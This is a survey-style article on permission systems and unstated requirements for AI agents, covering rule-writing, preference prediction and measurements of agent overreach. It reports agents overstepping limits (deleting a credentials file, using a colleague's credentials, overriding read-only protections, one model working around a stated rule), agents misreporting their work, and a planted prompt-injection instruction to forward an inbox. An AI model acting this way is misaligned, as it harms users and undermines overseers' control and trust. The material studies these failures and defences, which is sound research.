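Rules in ordinary language are easiest for the user, but in these systems a model usually has to translate them into something a program can check, and it may get the meaning wrong. Structured rules need no translation but are harder to write. Twelve of the 21 proposals don't rely on a model's judgement when enforcing their policies. None of the 21 combines little work for the user, a formally defined policy and predictable enforcement.

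*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a rule in any form can use only conditions the program can observe. A program can check a recipient's address, but it needs a model to judge whether a message is awkward.

Rules can also overlap. In *AC4A* (2026), a system that controls access to resources such as months of a calendar, a user who removes one permission may still have another that covers the same dates, and she has to notice this herself. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

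The commercial agents are better at letting users change their minds, but their settings don't always work as their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. A user would believe the chatbot always asked first, while a model was deciding when to ask. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the program to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

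### A model that writes rules for each task

If people write rules that are too coarse, a language model could write finer ones for them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names one tool and sets conditions on its inputs. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes a new policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more.

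In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then learns that it must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient.

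The system uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the calls allowed by the old and new policies. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, the change narrows the agent's authority and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending mail, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the user or an automatic setting can refuse it.

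Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks with planted instructions of this kind. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with it, even though the system approved every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

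GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist such attacks better. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8% of cases without protection and 0.5% with it. The human review is also a best case, since Yan's participants approved most of the overreach that their own rules required them to review.

A larger uncertainty is whether the method would stop an agent from overreaching when no attacker is involved. The model that writes the policy has to interpret the same incomplete request as the agent. If a user types "clean up my inbox", the model must decide whether the agent may delete anything, and the program will enforce a wrong decision exactly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead to a policy that allows too much.

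Experts can write better rules by hand than the model does. In a second set of attacks, 3.9% succeeded against the model's rules, but none succeeded against rules that included the researchers' own insight. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them, even with its checking tools.

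### Rules that grow out of single approvals

Users can also set standing rules when an agent asks for permission. When an agent wants to email a brochure to a customer, most products offer "allow once" or "always allow", and the second covers every future email with any attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a program that offers choices in between, such as always allowing the agent to send files from this folder to this recipient.

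Conleash describes each tool call on four scales: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. An approval sets a limit on every scale. A later call runs without a prompt if it stays within the limit on all four:

call is covered if call ≤ limit on source, destination, sensitivity and effect

If a user has approved searches in her sales folder, another search there runs automatically. A search of her whole home directory exceeds the limit on the first scale, so Conleash asks for her approval again. Users can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, and these prohibitions override any approval. A language model rates each call on the scales, and ordinary software then decides.

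Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 of the calls went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's automatic reviewer caught 6, and "always allow" for a whole tool caught none. However, the researchers used Conleash's own scales to decide which calls went beyond an approval, and the reviewer was never designed to apply those scales, so the comparison shows a difference in purpose more than in quality. Users might also have been happy with many of the 291 calls.

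A session had about 29 calls, and about six of them would have led to a new prompt. That is far fewer prompts than if the agent asked every time, but a developer with several sessions a day would still see dozens.

In a study of 16 users, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. Existing approvals covered 41.9% of the calls, and 15 participants preferred Conleash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "always allow" just to stop the prompts. People chose a narrower option when it also reduced the prompts, so some of the broad permissions in Claude Code's settings files may result from the options users were offered.

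Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and Conleash turned 45 of them into working rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to convert. A person would understand that instruction well enough but might wonder whether it covers making a backup.

Li and colleagues measured what people chose and how they felt about it, but did not report how often people refused requests they should have refused. This omission matters more for Conleash than for ordinary prompts, which approve one action at a time, because a user who wrongly widens a limit also approves the later actions within it. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises a similar problem with refusals, and recommends letting users refuse a single action without ruling out the whole approach.

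Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built *Janus*, a platform for comparing permission designs with simulated users, and tested six assistants on it. User input improved privacy and security, but no design was best in every context. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations show that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

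### Predicting what a user would permit

A program could also learn a user's preferences and answer for her, but only if her choices follow a pattern. They may not, because people's decisions about permissions depend on context. Yan cites a 2015 field study of Android phones by Wijesekera and colleagues on this point.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that request only. About 85% gave the same yes or no to every request about entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did for shopping, finance and travel.

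Even in a sensible category such as travel, a single rule can treat requests alike when people want them handled differently. In the travel questions, people chose "always" for 44% of requests involving a calendar but only 18% of those involving a cloud drive, which held passport scans and visa records.

People also differed from one another, but only on some subjects. The spread of answers implies that about 98% agreed about their music listening history, while they split roughly 55 to 45 on account credentials. A single default would therefore suit nearly everyone for listening history but be wrong for almost half of them for credentials.

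Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict the answers. It combined a language model applied to the user's earlier decisions with a method that finds people who have made similar choices. The program was right 66.9% of the time when given only facts such as the user's age and attitude to privacy, 77.7% when given the user's decisions on one to four requests, and 85.1% with the full history of 4 to 16 decisions. With only the choices of similar users, it was right 83.3% of the time, almost as often as with only the user's own history (84.4%).

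About 69% of the answers in the test data allowed sharing, so a program that always shared would have been right slightly more often than the one without any history. Adding a few past decisions therefore turns a useless prediction into a fairly good one. Even with the full history, the program would have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had said "never".

When the program answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of the requests. Wu and colleagues had also left out every answer that applied to only one occasion, and these were more than half of all the answers. If those are included, the program would settle about one request in nine and return the rest to the user.

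Past choices can also contain mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it 78% of the time, and a program trained on those answers would learn to share unneeded data too. Wu and colleagues suggest requiring more confidence in areas a user is worried about, and making no predictions for data on which people disagree. The program would then decide whether to share a user's taste in music, but she would still decide about her passwords and passport herself.

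## How agents fill in unstated requirements

Permissions define what an agent may do, but not most of what the user wants done. A user who lets her agent book trains may prefer to arrive the evening before a meeting and never think to mention it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic research that identifies underspecification as a common feature of human language, so agents will keep receiving underspecified requests however carefully people write. An agent can fill the gaps using the wording of the request, the user's history, habits from its training and the state of the environment.

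### Wording, history and habit

The philosopher Paul Grice observed in 1975 that people expect one another to give as much information as a conversation needs and no more. If a user asks for a train ticket to Leeds without naming a class, a cooperative listener concludes that an ordinary seat will do, because the user would have mentioned first class if she wanted it.

This inference goes wrong if the user is mistaken about what the listener knows. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use her credit card, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her overdrawn.

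Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could work out such hidden goals in planning puzzles. Each model received the user's stated goals, the real starting situation, what the user wrongly believed that situation to be, and the plan she expected the agent to follow. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It named all of them, with nothing extra, in only 15% to 56% of puzzles, and up to a quarter of its answers included goals the user didn't have. No model asked a question, but the prompt told them to name the goals and didn't invite questions. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones would probably do better.

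A user's history helps an agent fill gaps if her choices repeat. Wu and colleagues made much more accurate predictions about data sharing when they used past decisions. But a user who always books the cheapest seat may want a better one when she travels with her elderly mother. Without any history, the agent falls back on whatever it learned in training about what most people want.

### Preferences visible in the environment

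People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent can learn what they want from what they have already done. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase standing in the shortest path. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

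The algorithm simulates how Alice would have acted under different preferences and looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely:

p(state | preferences) = sum of p(history | preferences) over all histories that end in that state

This evidence can be strong. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 10% of her walks across the room. After 50 walks, the chance that it is still intact is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If she takes care, the chance is close to 100%, so the vase is about 200 times more likely to be intact if she is careful than if she isn't. If her usual route never passes the vase, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing from it.

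Shah and colleagues found this limit in tests in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided a vase near Alice's route but broke one that was only on its own route. It avoided the second vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken that vase.

The algorithm did better than a rule against changing anything. In one test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and Alice's instruction mentions only the door. Robots that avoided all side effects left the battery alone, and the train stopped. The algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and had the robot deliver the other battery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's suggested remedy, leaving every unmentioned attribute as it was, would have the same drawback as avoiding all side effects.

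In a mailbox, a folder of sixty receipts sorted by month is good evidence that the user wants to keep receipts. Nine thousand unread newsletters are harder to interpret, since she may want them or may never have had time to delete them. Unfinished work causes a similar problem for the algorithm. When it overestimated how long Alice had been picking apples, it inferred from the two apples in her basket that she didn't much want apples.

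It also needs a full model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features that might matter. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, uses learned features to extend the idea to more complex tasks. A language model has much of this knowledge from training and can attempt the same inference without a simulation, but only if it looks at the environment.

### Checking before each change

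Agents often act on a request without checking for relevant circumstances it doesn't mention. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on a checklist in her email. Her cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without checking the cart buys those as well.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Eleven runs failed mainly because the agent never fetched the information it needed. For example, an agent that had to delete a payment card from every app deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. In another 10 runs, the agent fetched the right information but then overlooked it.

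ACCORD adds a second model, which reviews every state-changing action before the agent takes it. This model receives the instruction, the proposed action and the record of the run so far. It picks out relevant facts the agent has already seen, looks up missing ones with read-only calls, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the agent sees the conflicting evidence but not the second model's assessment, and proposes a new action.

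| Model | Normal tasks, alone | Normal tasks, with ACCORD | Hard tasks, alone | Hard tasks, with ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |

The timing of the check matters. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini only to survey the apps before starting, it completed 61.9% of the normal tasks, slightly fewer than with no advice. It couldn't yet know which facts it would need. Telling it to inspect actual content instead of guessing raised the figure to 69.6%. Having it criticise its own proposed actions without new evidence lowered the figure to 60.1%.

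ACCORD needs extra model calls for every change. AppWorld's tasks suit it well because the apps usually contain the facts that settle what the user meant. An agent can look up what is in a cart, but not which of two equally good hotels the user would prefer.

### Research questions with missing details

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. They can't look up what the user meant to ask, so they depend heavily on her question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines questions from three junior researchers who used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. Whenever an answer fell short, the researchers rewrote the question and asked again. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question added information. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period or place), 37% lacked precise terminology,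 and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. The pairs include only questions whose first answer fell short, so these figures don't show how often people leave out something important.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. They gave both the complete and the shortened questions to three agents. A language model graded every answer against the complete question's requirements. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, on the benchmark ResearchQA.

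| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Across the three benchmarks, making all the changes lowered scores by 26% to 65%. Removing only preferences usually lowered them less, though only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions had any preferences to remove.

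Some of this loss is unavoidable. One question asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Deleting the mention of the operation left a question about bleeding in general, which a human expert would also have answered more broadly. DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other deletions made no difference. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema left the score at 1.0 because the answer still covered severe cases.

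The citations stayed about as accurate. With GPT-5.4, 70.9% of cited sources supported the claims they were cited for when the question was complete, and 68.8% did after all the changes. For DR Tulu, the figure stayed near 50%. A user who checks the sources may therefore find nothing wrong, even when the agent has answered a different question from the one she asked.

The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks with all the changes applied.

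| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

A reply that only asks a question presumably scores close to zero, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from sensibly asking for clarification. In three of the four types of shortened question, agents that stated an assumption lost more than agents that noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the more serious gaps, which would explain this even if stating assumptions does no harm. Stating an assumption also lets the user correct it, a benefit the scores don't measure.

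Wen and colleagues also traced where the words in the agents' searches came from. When questions were shortened, a larger share of the words came from outside the question, earlier searches and retrieved documents, and the researchers attribute these words to the model's training. Part of the increase arises because a shorter question offers fewer words to reuse. But the agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and found more new documents, though they didn't draw more on them in later searches.

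### How often models guess right

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the 20, and automatic checks, most of them by a language model, tested the output for all 20.

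In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather if it could affect an activity. Models probably learn common formatting habits in training, while conditional requirements cover special cases that are harder to foresee.

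The models also met, without seeing them, 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts. Many developers were apparently specifying things the model would have done anyway.

Models met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. Their success on the same requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the requirement was unstated. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

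Such a change is hard to notice. Suppose a requirement matters in 20% of tasks and the model then fails to meet it half the time, so that a failure shows up in one task out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a user must check n tasks, where:

1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This gives 29 tasks, and she would have to check that many again after every update.

### What happens when users state everything

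Yang and colleagues found that models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, which limits how well users can avoid this guesswork by stating every requirement. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each stood alone in the prompt. With 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. If failures were independent, only about 5% of GPT-4o's outputs would meet all 19 (0.85¹⁹).

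Some requirements work against each other. Telling a model to write for people with little coding knowledge made it less likely to describe how the code handles errors. About 11% of requirement pairs conflicted this way. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also found that tension between instructions is an important reason models follow fewer of them as the list grows. But Yang and colleagues also saw large drops without any obvious conflict, and attributed these to models' limited ability to attend to many requirements at once.

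Tests with longer lists show similar results. In IFScale, published in 2025, a model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models included 68% of the 500 words, and that most errors were omissions. Some reasoning models made almost no errors up to a certain number of words, then declined quickly. In Kutomanov's own test, which used rules for replacing words in meaningless text, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules at 95% accuracy. Current models are much stronger and can probably handle longer lists.

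Real instructions are harder to follow than lists of words. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of actual agent products. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of those instructions. Compliance also fell over 50-turn conversations in a 2026 test, by more than 11% with a single constraint and more than 38% with several. In another 2026 test, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% or more.

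### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, which averaged 641 words. Each agent ran with the developers' file, with a file written by a language model, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. The model-written files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of a run by 23%.

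The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times if it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the developers' files included an overview of the code, but agents with a file found the relevant code no faster than agents without one. Agents could already find it by searching.

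Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, and they had first rewritten the task descriptions to make them precise. This leaves little room for a file to help. A developer may want everyone to use `uv` even if the code passes the tests without it, so the success rate misses much of what these files are for.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models, in 288 runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study had only 17 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Khatri also found that runs that nearly succeeded had mostly failed because the agent lacked skill, for example by choosing the wrong design, and no fact about the project would have helped.

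One line in one of the files, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did change what an agent did. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri found it by looking through the data afterwards. It makes sense, though, because an agent has to wait for the tests to learn that they are slow, whereas it can learn how a project is organised by reading it.

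### Which details are worth stating

Yang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when a detail is worth adding. As the number of requirements rose from one to 19, GPT-4o's average success rate fell by 13.7 percentage points, or about 0.76 points for each requirement added. If a user with ten stated requirements added an eleventh, the success rates for the first ten would fall by about 7.6 points in total, and the model would meet the new one about 91% of the time.

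| How often the model would meet it unstated | Gain from stating it | Loss on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | At most 2 points | 7.6 points |
| 83% | About 8 points | 7.6 points |
| 20% | About 71 points | 7.6 points |

If all eleven requirements matter equally, the new one is worth stating only if the model would otherwise meet it less than about 83% of the time. If it matters more than the others, it is worth stating even if the model would usually meet it anyway. With a newer model, each extra line probably interferes less with the others, but the model may also infer more requirements on its own.

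Yang and colleagues tested this kind of selection. They started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and had a program search for the best subset to keep. The program dropped about half of them, and Llama 3.3's success across all 20 requirements rose by 3.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from product descriptions. The other two tasks improved by two points or less, but about half of their stated requirements were also unnecessary.

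A user can run the same test by hand by removing a line from her policy, giving the agent a few typical tasks and checking whether anything changes. She can use copies or drafts if a mistake would be serious. In her mailbox, she could probably drop "keep my receipts", since most people want that and her folders show that she does too. She would need to keep "leave the school's bulletins in my inbox until the event is over", because it is a conditional rule about one sender that the agent could not guess.

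## How agents fill in unstated limits

If an agent misses an unstated requirement, the result usually shows it. A user who wanted to arrive the evening before her meeting will see the wrong date on her ticket. But the result may not show that an agent broke an unstated limit. Suppose she asks her agent to answer a customer's email about an outage, and it sends a good reply but also comments on her company's internal ticket about the incident. She won't find out about the comment by checking the reply.

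*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this happens in office work, using 201 tasks with email, calendars and tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays every change the agent made and checks separately whether the task succeeded and whether any change was off the list. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure is too high because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and had no goal to check, so every run on them counted as a success. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

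A model's success rate is also a poor guide to how well it keeps to limits. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6% of tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. Agents broke limits about twice as often when the item they had to change was linked to others, such as one meeting in a recurring series.

### What counts as overreach

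Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define overreach formally. An action is overreach if:

action is not in A, and (it changes something, or it reads something on the sensitive list)

A is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action might change files, running programs, network connections or a project's version history, among other things. The researchers fix the sensitive list in advance, and it covers items such as login keys and the command history. An agent can therefore read ordinary files freely, and it does not overreach by considering a forbidden action without taking it.

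The definition mentions neither harm nor the success of the task, so it matches the authorisation standard described earlier. It also shares that standard's main difficulty, that somebody has to decide what a request implicitly authorises. The researchers decide this for each test scenario before any agent runs.

The main example is a folder of five files that a user casually asks an agent to tidy. Two files, `scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`, are junk, and two others are the project's description and notes. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files and still passed the test for success, because the scratch file was gone. Three of the four agent products given this request destroyed the credentials.

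Looking before acting helped agents with unstated requirements, but it is less certain to help here. Files like `.env.old` are on the sensitive list, so even reading this one could count as overreach. The agent can always leave the file alone or ask.

### What one omitted statement costs

Qu and colleagues also measured what happens when a user doesn't state a limit. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except for a block headed "Scope of consent" that stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and with runtime prompts switched off, so only the agent's own judgement could restrain it.

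| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

The most striking result, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, came from Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI rather than one of Anthropic's. In that setup, 13 of the 76 scenarios went wrong only when the statement was missing.

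This experiment comes closer than any other to measuring the effect of omitting one statement, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose these scenarios by hand and regard the differences as an upper bound. When they reran MiniMax-M2.7's test without the statement, using a different random seed, overreach was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The statement also mattered much less in a larger set of 500 scenarios, in which they varied the style of the request, the files and the distractions as well.

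| How the limit was stated | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| As a hint in the project's README file | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Explicitly | 11.8% | 10.1% |

These differences of about three points could easily be chance. If they are real, roughly four fifths of the overreach remained even with an explicit limit. So leaving the limit unstated may add 17 points of overreach in scenarios sensitive to the omission and about three in a broader mix.

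The automatic rules that counted overreach also flagged some harmless runs. Qu and colleagues report that two people reviewed 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario. The reviewers could see the rules' results as they worked, which may have made them agree with the rules more often.

### Matching the text or learning from it

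Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given written limits stops inferring where the limits are and matches its actions to the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats this reading. If this reading is right, an agent's good behaviour under written limits is little evidence of how it would behave without them.

But the statement also contains information. A person asked to tidy a folder would delete less if someone told her which files she could touch, and that wouldn't mean she was merely matching the text. Both readings predict the fall in overreach, so the paired experiment can't distinguish between them. A better test would add a statement to tasks whose limits are already clear. An agent that infers limits well should behave the same with or without it.

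Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on each side in *OverAct*, a study of agents that look up private data through tools. Checking a bank balance needs one tool, for example, but an agent may also fetch the user's transaction history. The researchers wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all needing the same tools, and set no explicit limit. Seven models called almost exactly the tools they needed when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. Agents can evidently infer a limit from the task if the wording is specific enough, which supports the information reading.

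In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a list of permitted tools that included some the task did not need. Unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of unnecessary tools. An agent that worked out what the task required would have ignored those tools, so this result supports the matching reading. Agents probably infer limits from a clear request but also treat whatever a list permits as something they may as well use.

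Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents behave as if missing a needed tool were much worse than calling an unnecessary one. Let θ be the chance that the task needs a tool. Calling it risks an unnecessary call, with an expected cost of (1 − θ) × c₊, while leaving it out risks an omission, with an expected cost of θ × c₋. Calling is the cheaper choice if:

θ > c₊ / (c₊ + c₋)

If omitting a needed tool call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request leaves many more tools above that threshold than a precise one does. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the pattern, since they did not measure how the models weigh these errors internally.

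They count every call beyond the literal request as excess, which is stricter than what users want. People who judged 340 of these calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. The unwanted share was 93.3% after precise requests but only 63.9% after vague ones, where some of the extra data answered a question the user would probably have asked next.

### The same model in different products

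The product around a model also affects how often the model overreaches. On the set of 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, an open-source agent that they describe as asking before it continues, with three products that act by default.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
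| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands still completed the most tasks, 74.8%, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the other products.

A second experiment reversed the ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested the same four products with five models on 10,000 benign tasks. The agents overreached in 19.51% of them. Rates ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands had the highest average, 36.16%, while the other three averaged between 11.20% and 16.08%.

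SNARE, by contrast, was designed to provoke overreach. It added pressure to the tasks, such as a claim that the work was urgent, and gave more runs to the kinds of scenario that had already produced overreach. It also counted any file an agent added or deleted without being asked as overreach, even if the user would have accepted the change, so a stray notes file counted the same as a deleted credentials file. The researchers say that 19.51% shows how often their method can elicit overreach and does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work.

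OpenHands' good result thus depends on the scenarios and on what counts as a breach. There is stronger evidence that the choice of product matters. In SNARE, differences between products accounted for 56% of the explained variation, differences between models for 21%, and particular combinations of product and model for the rest. A user who moves her rules to another product should therefore test them again, even if the model stays the same.

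### Continuing real coding sessions

Invented scenarios can look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used 100 real coding sessions that developers had made public. They cut each session partway through and had a different model take over as the agent. A second model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tool calls, and a judge model scored only what happened after the cut. The judge rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. In 5 of the 900 runs, the agent questioned in its output whether it was in a test.

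The researchers steered every session into three situations with each of three recent models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Situation | Overreach | Sessions out of 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | The agent changes files | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's credentials are nearby | The agent uses them | 1 to 6 |
| The agent needs to edit a read-only file | The agent overrides the protection | 87 to 94 |

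Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the sessions that contained only questions, such as why some code was slow. Some of this is understandable, since people often phrase requests as questions. The judge also counted edits to comments and documentation. A human reviewer checked ten of these runs and disagreed with the judge on three, all involving only such edits. If only changes to working code counted, the rates could be about half as high, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

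The rates for the colleague's credentials are low partly because the agent never came across them in some runs. The results for the read-only file are harder to interpret, because without a rule, an agent could mistake a limit that someone had set on purpose for a broken setting. Lim and Neo therefore reran the same 100 sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped overriding the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions.

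The rule closed the gap for two of the models by supplying the missing fact. Kimi K3 needed the fact too, since its override rate fell from at least 87 to 13, but missing information can't explain the 13 overrides that remained. In one of them, the model acknowledged the rule and then tried to work around it. Lim and Neo did not test a rule for the other two situations, so it is unknown whether a line such as "answer questions without changing files" would work as well.

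### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

These experiments create a situation and count what the agent does. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. They used a language model to search the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. An episode could belong to more than one category.

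| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% |
| It made an error in running a command or tool | 2.87% |

Two patterns recurred when agents went beyond the request. Agents treated a question or discussion as permission to edit, much as in the continued sessions, or treated a narrow task as permission to do a wider one.

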